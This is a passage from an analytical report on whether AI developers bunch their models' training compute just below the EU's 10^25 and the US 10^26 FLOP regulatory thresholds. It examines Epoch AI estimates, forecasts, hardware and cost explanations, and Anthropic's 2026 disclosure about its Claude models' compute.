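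| | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | July 2024 | 7.93 | Confident |
| 7.94–10 | Reka Core | Reka AI | April 2024 | 8.4 | Speculative |
| | Grok-1.5 | xAI | March 2024 | 9.3 | Speculative |
| 10–12.6 | Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 10 | Confident |
| | Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | March 2024 | 10 | Speculative |
| | Metabrain | Saudi Aramco | March 2024 | 10.5 | Likely |
| | Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 11 | High-precision |
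| | Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 11.2 | Likely |
| | GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 12 | Likely |
| 12.6–15.85 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2024 | 15.8 | Speculative |
| 15.85–20 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 16.4 | Speculative |
| | Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 18 | Confident |

The next table extends the count to both thresholds.

| Band (FLOP) | All models | High-confidence only |
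|---|---|---|
| 3.16–3.98 × 10^24 | 6 | 3 |
| 3.98–5.01 × 10^24 | 3 | 1 |
| 5.01–6.31 × 10^24 | 2 | 0 |
| 6.31–7.94 × 10^24 | 6 | 3 |
| 7.94 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 2 | 0 |
| **EU threshold** | | |
| 1.00–1.26 × 10^25 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.26–1.58 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.58–2.00 × 10^25 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.00–2.51 × 10^25 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.51–3.16 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.16–3.98 × 10^25 | 5 | 1 |
| 3.98–5.01 × 10^25 | 2 | 0 |
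| 5.01–6.31 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.31–7.94 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.94 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 | 0 |
| **US threshold** | | |
| 1.00–1.26 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.26–1.58 × 10^26 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.58–3.98 × 10^26 (four bands) | 0 | 0 |
| 3.98–5.01 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 |

The number of models rises from two just below 10^25 FLOP to six just above it, whereas bunching would produce a drop. The sharpest drops are from six to two at 7.94 × 10^24 FLOP and from six to one at 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, and no law uses either value as a threshold. With so few models, a drop of that size at 10^25 FLOP would have been only weak evidence of bunching.

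Counts in bands this narrow also depend on small differences. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, misses the band next to the threshold by less than 0.2%. A wider comparison is safer, and its width can be taken from the theoretical model of training runs. In that model, at the compliance cost estimated by The Future Society, developers would trim runs planned at up to 1.48 times the threshold. Eight AI models are below 10^25 FLOP by no more than that factor, and six are above it by no more than that factor. If all the developers concerned had avoided the threshold, there would be no models in the upper range. If the law had no effect and each model were equally likely to be on either side, eight or more of the 14 would be below the threshold about 40% of the time.

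Of the five high-confidence estimates, three are below 10^25 FLOP and two are above it. The three below are for Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's two 70-billion-parameter models. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B on the same day as the 405-billion-parameter version, which is far above 10^25, so Meta had less to gain by keeping the smaller model below the threshold.

### How firm the closest estimates are

The positions of the two models immediately below the threshold are not based on anything known about their total compute. Epoch AI had no training details for Grok-1.5, so it took the geometric mean of its estimates for the models before and after it, Grok-1 (2.9 × 10^24 FLOP) and Grok-2 (2.96 × 10^25 FLOP). The result, 9.26 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to the threshold only because those two estimates are about equally far from it on a logarithmic scale.

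Epoch AI based its estimate for Reka Core on the company's approximate peak chip count, 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s. It assumed that they all ran for two months at 50% utilisation, which gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming twelve more days of training would raise the estimate above 10^25, while assuming 30% utilisation would lower it to about 5 × 10^24.

The estimates for models just above the threshold are not much more reliable. Epoch AI recorded Inflection-2 at 1.001 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company had reported only a rounded 10^25, and according to a note on the entry, the last digit is a quirk of the database software. For Metabrain, Epoch AI multiplied 250 billion parameters by the seven trillion "data points" mentioned in a press report, treating each data point as a token. The estimate for GLM-4 uses an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters, and with 166 billion the model would be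 below the threshold.

Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million on training Mistral Large. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP by assuming that Mistral spent the full €20 million, at €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. At the same price and utilisation, €17 million would have bought about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Inflection-2.5 is the clearest case of judgement moving a model across the threshold. Inflection AI said the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI entered it at 10^25. Epoch AI notes that the company may have had a different figure for GPT-4 in mind. If the company believed that GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% of it would be exactly 10^25. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so 40% of GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25.

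Compute estimates can vary widely even for models with good disclosure. For Llama 3.1 70B, the parameter and token counts give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the 7 million chip-hours that Meta reported give 9.98 × 10^24 at an assumed 40% utilisation. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean of the two. Llama 3 70B has a similar pair of estimates, 6.3 × 10^24 and 9.81 × 10^24. An analyst who used only chip-hours would find both models within 2% of the European threshold of 10^25 and might well suspect that Meta had aimed for it, even though the estimates from parameters and tokens are about 37% below it.

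The table shows how the split changes under these alternatives.

| Treatment | Nearest band on each side (below : above) | Within a factor of 1.48 (below : above) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates as Epoch AI recorded them | 2 : 6 | 8 : 6 |
| Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24 | 3 : 5 | 9 : 5 |
| Mistral Large at a cost of €17 million | 3 : 5 | 9 : 5 |
| Both Llama models by parameters and tokens | 2 : 6 | 6 : 6 |
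| Both Llama models by chip-hours | 4 : 6 | 8 : 6 |
| Inflection-2.5 and Mistral Large lowered, Llama models by chip-hours | 6 : 4 | 10 : 4 |

The last row, with ten of 14 models below the threshold, looks like mild bunching, but chance alone would put ten or more there about 9% of the time. An analyst who could pick any row could report either mild bunching or its opposite. To prevent this, the analyst would have to choose the estimates before counting the models.

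### Models that cannot be placed

Eight of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have no numerical estimate. They include OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three video generators. Epoch AI judged from the models' performance and their developers' resources that they were above 10^25 FLOP, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

Epoch AI's classifications of video generators depend heavily on comparison with one model, Meta's Movie Gen. Meta reported that training it took slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI put OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 above the threshold because they produced better video than Movie Gen and their developers had plenty of compute. It assumed that worse-performing models released within a year of Movie Gen had used less compute than Movie Gen. Movie Gen belongs below the threshold, but *Compute-intensive models* has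 no entry for it near the threshold, so it is not in the tally. Adding it would make the wider split nine to six.

Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP, but it could not confidently rule out that they were above it. Some have estimates whose intervals include the threshold. Others have too little public information for an estimate, but their high leaderboard rankings and their developers' wealth suggest they might exceed it. The video models Kling and Seedance are among the 22. If all 22 were above the threshold, the mid-2025 total would be 55 instead of 33.

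Some of the 22 are probably already in the tally. GPT-4o mini, for example, has a 90% interval from 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Such placements can be imprecise. An Epoch AI note describes the compute of Amazon's Nova Pro as "probably just below 1e25", based on how fast Amazon serves the model, but the recorded figure is 6.0 × 10^24. Using the note's description instead of the recorded figure would add another model to the band just below the threshold.

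The doubt applies in both directions, since GPT-4's interval also extends below 10^25 and Epoch AI still lists it among the 33. But the search for the mid-2025 list was one-sided, because Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed 10^25. That search could easily miss a model with middling scores trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and so leave out some of the models most needed for a bunching test.

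### Before and after the European duties

Five of the six models just above 10^25 came out between November 2023 and March 2024, before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and more than a year before its duties applied. Developers must have chosen the size of those runs even earlier, in some cases before the threshold was settled. These models are therefore weak evidence of how developers respond to the threshold.

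Fourteen models are within a factor of 1.48 of the threshold. This table divides them by release date. The last row uses Epoch AI's August 2026 table.

| Release | Below 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2024 | 6 | 5 |
| August 2024 to mid-2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026, to August | 1 | 0 |

The high-confidence estimates split two to one before August 2024 and one to one in the following year, and there are none in 2026. In the full count, the share of models below the threshold rises over time, as it would if developers were avoiding the threshold, but the four models after August 2024 are far too few to establish a trend. All four come from Chinese developers, so the later rows also cover a different group of companies from the first row.

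The one model from 2026 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It is closer to the threshold than any other model below it, and it was released when the duties applied. Taken alone, its size and timing are consistent with avoidance, but Epoch AI rates the estimate only as Likely, and the model would be above the threshold if the estimate omitted just over 3% of the compute. There is also no public estimate of a 2026 run at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to compare it with.

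### Around 10^26

Only two of the 25 models with compute estimates on the mid-2025 list are above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The next largest is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, so the list has no models just below the American threshold of 10^26, where models kept small enough to avoid it would be.

The later revision of GPT-4.5's estimate to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP leaves even fewer models in the range below the 10^26 threshold. The next model down is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25, and that estimate was preliminary because Meta was still training the model. Claude Opus 4 could be on either side of the threshold, since Epoch AI reasoned in 2025 that Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

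President Biden's executive order used the 10^26 threshold from October 2023 to January 2025. The highest estimate for a model released in that period is 5.0 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so few developers were close enough to the threshold for the order to make them stop short. xAI released Grok-3, which is estimated at more than four times the threshold, on 17 February 2025. This was four weeks after President Trump revoked the order, but xAI must have decided on a run of that size earlier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 100 days as a typical length for the largest runs, partly on the basis of Grok-3. On that figure, xAI did most of the training while the order was in force.

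No American model from 2026 has a public compute estimate, so the count since California's law took effect that January is zero on both sides of the threshold.

### Forecasts of how many models would cross

A coarser test compares the number of models above a threshold with earlier trends, so it doesn't depend on where individual models fall. If many developers were staying below the threshold, the number would be lower than those trends implied. Two forecasts from spring 2025 give a rough idea of the trends.

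*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI and assigned 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release. It divided that compute among models of different sizes using the 2017 to 2023 pattern, in which each tenfold step up in size received roughly ten times as much compute. Epoch AI instead projected the size of each year's largest run and spread the other models below it according to their historical distribution.

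Neither forecast includes any effect of regulation. Kumar and Manning warn that their totals would be too high if the rules made large models less attractive to release. Avoidance would therefore make the actual totals fall short of the forecasts.

| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median (other scenarios) | Count from public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | – | 24 |
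| 10^25, mid-2025 | about 34, halfway between year-end medians | – | 33 |
| 10^26, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | about 10 | 3 to 6 |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) | 3 to 6, as of August 2026 |
| 10^27, end of 2026 | 2 (0–5) | – | 0, as of September 2026 |

At 10^25, the forecast and the count agree almost exactly. The match for the end of 2024 was easy to achieve because Kumar and Manning had set that year's largest model to its known size. The mid-2025 figure is a slightly better test, but it still dates from before the duties applied. There is no comparable list for any later date.

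Public figures are incomplete, so the number of models above 10^26 FLOP can only be given as a range, from three to six. Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are clearly above it on current estimates. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The upper limit is six because Grok-3, released in 2025, was the first model to cross 10^26, and the August 2026 table has only six models from 2025 above 10^25 and none from 2026.

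At the end of 2025, the count was inside Kumar and Manning's interval and four to seven models below Epoch AI's median. Avoidance is a poor explanation for that shortfall, because companies had no American duties at 10^26 from late January 2025 until the end of the year. Epoch AI's method also missed by a similar amount when tested on past data, where its two-year predictions of the annual number of new models were off by about five on average.

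The gap for 2026 looks much larger, with at most six models against medians of 24 and 30, but this is also where missing compute estimates matter most. Epoch AI built its forecast on models with compute estimates, which in 2023 were 44 of the 70 notable base models. In the August 2026 table, only two of the 31 models dated 2026 have a compute estimate. The two groups are defined slightly differently, but a fall from 63% to 6% in the share of models with estimates could produce a shortfall of this size without any change in what developers train. If between six and nine of the other 29 models were above 10^26, the total would reach the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval.

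Some of the shortfall may also be real and unrelated to the law. GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in scaling to a chip shortage and newly discovered, cheaper ways to improve models. The count at 10^27 fits this explanation. No law in force uses that value, yet the public data show no model above it, whereas Kumar and Manning's median was two. Zero is within their interval, so the comparison is only suggestive. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that the next main training run of that size was unlikely before 2027.

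Even with complete data, the forecasts are too imprecise to be used to detect the amount of avoidance that theory predicts. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 imply 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If those were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and developers cut every run planned at between 10^25 and 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP to just below the European threshold of 10^25, about nine models would move below it. The total above the threshold would fall from 77 to 68, well inside the forecast interval of 51 to 119. At 10^26, where theory predicts avoidance only for runs planned at up to 1.18 times the threshold, the total would fall from 24 to about 22.

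## Hardware, cost and design reasons for runs near the thresholds

Some models would end up close to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP even if no law mentioned those numbers. Regulators chose the thresholds with existing models in mind, and ordinary clusters, budgets and model sizes can result in training compute just under either one.

### How regulators chose the values

In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier of AI development between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They thought the EU meant to cover models at that frontier and larger ones, while President Biden's executive order covered only models larger than any that existed. The AI Act supports their view of the EU's aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

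The 10^25 FLOP threshold was at the frontier of training compute, so some models were bound to fall close to it. The cluster of models around it in 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence of avoidance unless more models fall just below the threshold, and fewer just above it, than would be expected without regulation.

This also affects the choice of placebo thresholds. By 2024, 10^24 FLOP was far below the frontier, so a different mix of developers trained models of that size. In early 2024, 10^25 was about a fifth of the largest estimate, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25, so a fairer placebo for any other year is a fifth of that year's largest run.

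### Growth past a fixed threshold

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold per year. At that rate, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Developers with less compute reach each threshold later.

OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. If frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year, it passed 10^25 FLOP in about October 2022, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have reached that level in about March 2024. The five models that Epoch AI places just above 10^25 roughly fit this estimate. Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, Mistral AI and Saudi Aramco released them between November 2023 and March 2024.

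Growth alone will also put some models just below a threshold. Suppose a developer releases one main model a year, each with five times the compute of the last. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 6.8 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP covers 24% of a fivefold increase. About a quarter of developers would therefore release a model in that range, and another quarter would release one in the equally wide range above 10^25. If compute only triples each year, both shares rise to 35%.

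A growing developer passes through the range just below a threshold once, and its next model is usually well above it. Two successive main models at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be harder to explain by growth. DeepSeek is the obvious developer to watch. Epoch AI's estimates rise from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 to 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the same proportional increase would take its next model to about 2.9 × 10^25. If the next model is also just below 10^25, the remaining explanations would be the law and a limited supply of chips.

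### Clusters, schedules and budgets

At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 reaches 10^26 in 29 days.

Large developers often train for longer than that. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Over 90 days, 16,000 H100s would perform 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the EU threshold. But 3,000 H100s would perform 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time, and 30,000 would perform 9.2 × 10^25. Both totals are 8% below a legal threshold, even though they result only from a round number of chips and a three-month schedule.

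Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. In nine months, 1,000 H100s perform about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer with that many chips would therefore have a practical limit just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if it ignored the AI Act.

Round budgets can also put runs just below the thresholds. At Clark's 2024 prices, $10 million buys 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and $100 million buys 9.6 × 10^25. Bunching caused by budgets would move upward as compute gets cheaper, while bunching caused by the law would stay just below 10^25 for as long as the law kept that threshold. *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices follow, the same $10 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year later.

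A developer that has chips for a fixed period cannot be sure of a run's final compute, because utilisation is hard to predict. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small open model, gives measured utilisation of 21% in the main pretraining run, 14% in training on long texts, and under 10% in post-training. The totals in *Thomson* (2026), another developer's report, imply an average of about 65%. Over 18 days, 16,000 H100s would perform 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 21% utilisation and 1.6 × 10^25 at 65%.

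A developer that instead fixes the number of parameters and tokens will reach its planned total compute at any utilisation, but will take longer if the cluster runs badly. Scheduling records could therefore help to identify avoidance. A run that fell short because of hardware trouble would have used all its booked time, while a run that the developer cut for legal reasons would have left chips free before the booking ended.

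### Chip generations and chip supply

Replacing old chips with new ones can carry a developer over a threshold in one jump. This table assumes 8,192 chips running for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

| Chip | Peak FLOP per second | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| H100 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

If many developers had clusters of this size, their models would bunch at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, with few between there and 1.9 × 10^25. This would look like a response to a notch, with excess mass below 10^25 and missing mass above. Unlike a regulatory notch, however, the upgrade from A100s to H100s would also leave a similar gap between 2.6 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24, where no law has a threshold.

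Chip shortages are a poor explanation for the largest American developers stopping at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a shortage could well have ruled out a run that large. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would have needed only a fifth of its chips for a month.

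Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

Chinese developers have much less computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. That is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in three days if a single developer had all of them, so China's chip supply doesn't impose a common limit of 10^25 FLOP on its developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 both used slightly more than that.

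A chip shortage would limit each company to the chips it could get, so training compute totals should be scattered. It would also hold back Chinese developers that sell nothing in Europe and so have no reason to avoid the EU duties. If only developers with European customers stopped just below 10^25 FLOP, chip supply would be a much weaker explanation.

### Standard sizes and models that are cheap to serve

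Many developers reuse the same parameter counts and amounts of data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used this combination for Llama 3 70B and trained the smaller and larger models in the family on about the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B corresponds to a slightly larger model trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

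Memory limits are a practical reason for such sizes. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two H100s. A somewhat larger model would need a third chip for every copy the developer runs.

This table gives the compute for some round combinations, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Active parameters | 10 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
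|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 70 billion | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 billion | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |

Three of the 12 combinations are between 8.4 × 10^24 and 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and none is between 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. If developers chose among these combinations for purely technical reasons, their models would bunch below the EU threshold and leave a gap above it.

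The individual inputs can help to tell this apart from avoidance. A developer fitting a run under the threshold might train on an odd amount of data, such as 23 trillion tokens when its other models got 30 trillion. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) allows such a comparison for the model closest to the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

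6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens. Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, so its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is so far below the threshold that DeepSeek had no legal reason to limit Flash's data, yet it trained Pro on slightly more. DeepSeek is therefore unlikely to have cut Pro's data to stay under 10^25 FLOP, though it could still have chosen Pro's parameter count with the threshold in mind.

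DeepSeek's post-training is also evidence against avoidance. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist versions for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The formula covers only pretraining. Adding even 6% for post-training, the figure that Epoch AI's data imply for DeepSeek's earlier model R1, would take the total past 10^25 FLOP. It is unclear how much of the specialists' training the EU would count, but a developer determined to stay below the threshold would probably have left more room.

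Serving costs give developers another reason to keep models small. Producing a token takes a third of the compute of training on one, so serving 45 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training on 15 trillion. A developer that expects heavy use can save money by using fewer parameters, even if it has to train on more data to maintain quality.

Developers of small, cheap models also have the most to gain from staying under a threshold, so their legal and commercial motives are difficult to separate. When more data is available, a developer that chose a small model to reduce serving costs can keep the same number of parameters and train for longer, exceeding 10^25 FLOP, whereas one that chose it to stay under the legal threshold would have to stop adding data or shrink the model further.

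### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a leading developer scaling down a training run, and the reduction has no obvious connection to regulation. Epoch AI's median estimate for the model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch thinks the true figure was likely below 10^26. Its current estimate for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, is 3.8 × 10^26. If both estimates are right, OpenAI went from nearly four times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to half of it.

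Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold, keep post-training compute about the same, and get the same performance.

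This does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Larger models are slower to test, good post-training data takes time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Lower serving costs may also have been a reason, but Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

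Epoch AI does not mention regulation in its explanation, and the dates and sizes support leaving it out. The executive order had lapsed in January 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 the month after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 was also far above the EU threshold. Even if OpenAI had been planning for the Californian law, it could have increased the model's compute by half and remained under 10^26 FLOP. In the theoretical model of training runs, a developer trims a run modestly and stops close to the threshold, so a tenfold cut in pretraining is much too large to fit.

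Post-training compute offers another way to test whether developers are avoiding the thresholds. All the laws that use these thresholds today count it, so a developer trying to stay below one has to limit post-training as well as pretraining. Under Epoch AI's account, a developer would cut pretraining but expand post-training as fast as it could.

The same shift may explain why so many leading models fall between the two legal thresholds. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In the count of public estimates, 13 models fall between 2.0 × 10^25 and 6.3 × 10^25. This substantial cluster is in a range where no law has a threshold, so an analyst who found a similar one just below 10^26 would need to rule out the same cause.

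### Efficiency gains and the largest runs of 2026

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate: the compute needed halves every eight months, falls threefold each year, or falls fourfold each year. At the threefold rate, a developer that needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model last year could match its performance this year with 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new run would fall below the EU threshold even if the developer had not considered the law.

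*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recent gain of about this size. The model uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and performs about as well on many benchmarks. The report attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data. If the new model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, like Pro, its training would have used at most 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the 16-billion figure. If DeepSeek had only wanted to avoid the threshold, it could probably have used any amount of compute between that and 10^25 FLOP.

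If efficiency is the cause, compute should fall by similar, though not necessarily identical, factors for models far from the thresholds and for those just above them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales, which would let the largest developers cut their compute the most.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs, better methods or both could explain the faster fall, but the loss figures alone do not show how much each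 contributed. The figures also leave out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Even so, efficiency gains could bring a model close to the American threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about 14 months earlier. If methods improved three- to fourfold a year, GPT-5.5 would have needed between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the loss that GPT-4.5 reached with 3.8 × 10^26. This very rough calculation puts GPT-5.5 around 10^26 a few months after California's law took effect, without assuming any response to the law.

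Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The largest runs have stayed well above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest with a public estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and guessed that a larger successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of nearly 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. If the largest runs have fallen that far behind the trend, the American threshold is not the reason, because they already exceed it.

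Slower growth would, however, leave more models just below 10^26 by coincidence. Theory predicts avoidance within a factor of 1.18 below the threshold. A developer that releases one main model a year and increases its compute fivefold each time has about a 10% chance of landing in that range as its compute grows past the threshold. If its compute only doubles each year, the chance is 24%.

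## What developers have said and done about the thresholds

Developers know why they chose the size of a training run, but counting the models near a threshold cannot show their reasons. Anthropic has made the most informative public statement so far about training compute and a legal threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people generally overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its models. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes McCandlish as the company's chief architect and says the post quickly set off discussion among researchers and policy specialists.

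According to IT之家, McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. On this view, regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would help competitors but thought the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

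The disclosure omits most of the data needed for a bunching test. McCandlish did not give total training compute for any model or list the models below the threshold. "Most" may include small models that any developer would train with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Several releases may also share a base model and so reflect a single decision about compute.

McCandlish also did not set out a full accounting method. backslashN, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, reported that McCandlish had clarified on X that the figures include post-training. If this second-hand report is right, the figures are closer to California's legal total, which also counts post-training. It is still unclear how Anthropic treats synthetic data and models distilled from larger ones.

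The totals also cover only a small part of what Anthropic spends on compute. At Clark's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1% of the company's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers and experiments, which the laws do not count towards a model's training compute.

### Outside estimates

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov revised the assumptions behind that figure without giving a new total. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, supplies one:

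| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Implied pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The implied compute falls by a factor of four because there are half as many chips and each H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s would take about 85 days to perform 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a plausible length for a large run.

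Nesov changed these assumptions to fit McCandlish's statement, so the revised figure does not independently confirm it. The revision does show how far off a careful outside estimate can be. Nesov had worked backwards from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, and several combinations of model size, chip efficiency and training data fit those equally well.

The revised figure is for pretraining only. If post-training made up 20% of total compute, the total would be 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, within 10% of the American threshold. At 6%, it would be 7.8 × 10^25. Anthropic has not published post-training's share, so an analyst could describe the same model as either just below the threshold or well below it.

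Comparing the disclosure with older estimates could also create a false impression of avoidance. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the estimate was speculative and the model may have been below the threshold. If the estimate is taken as fact, McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic went from above the threshold to below it just as California's law took effect.

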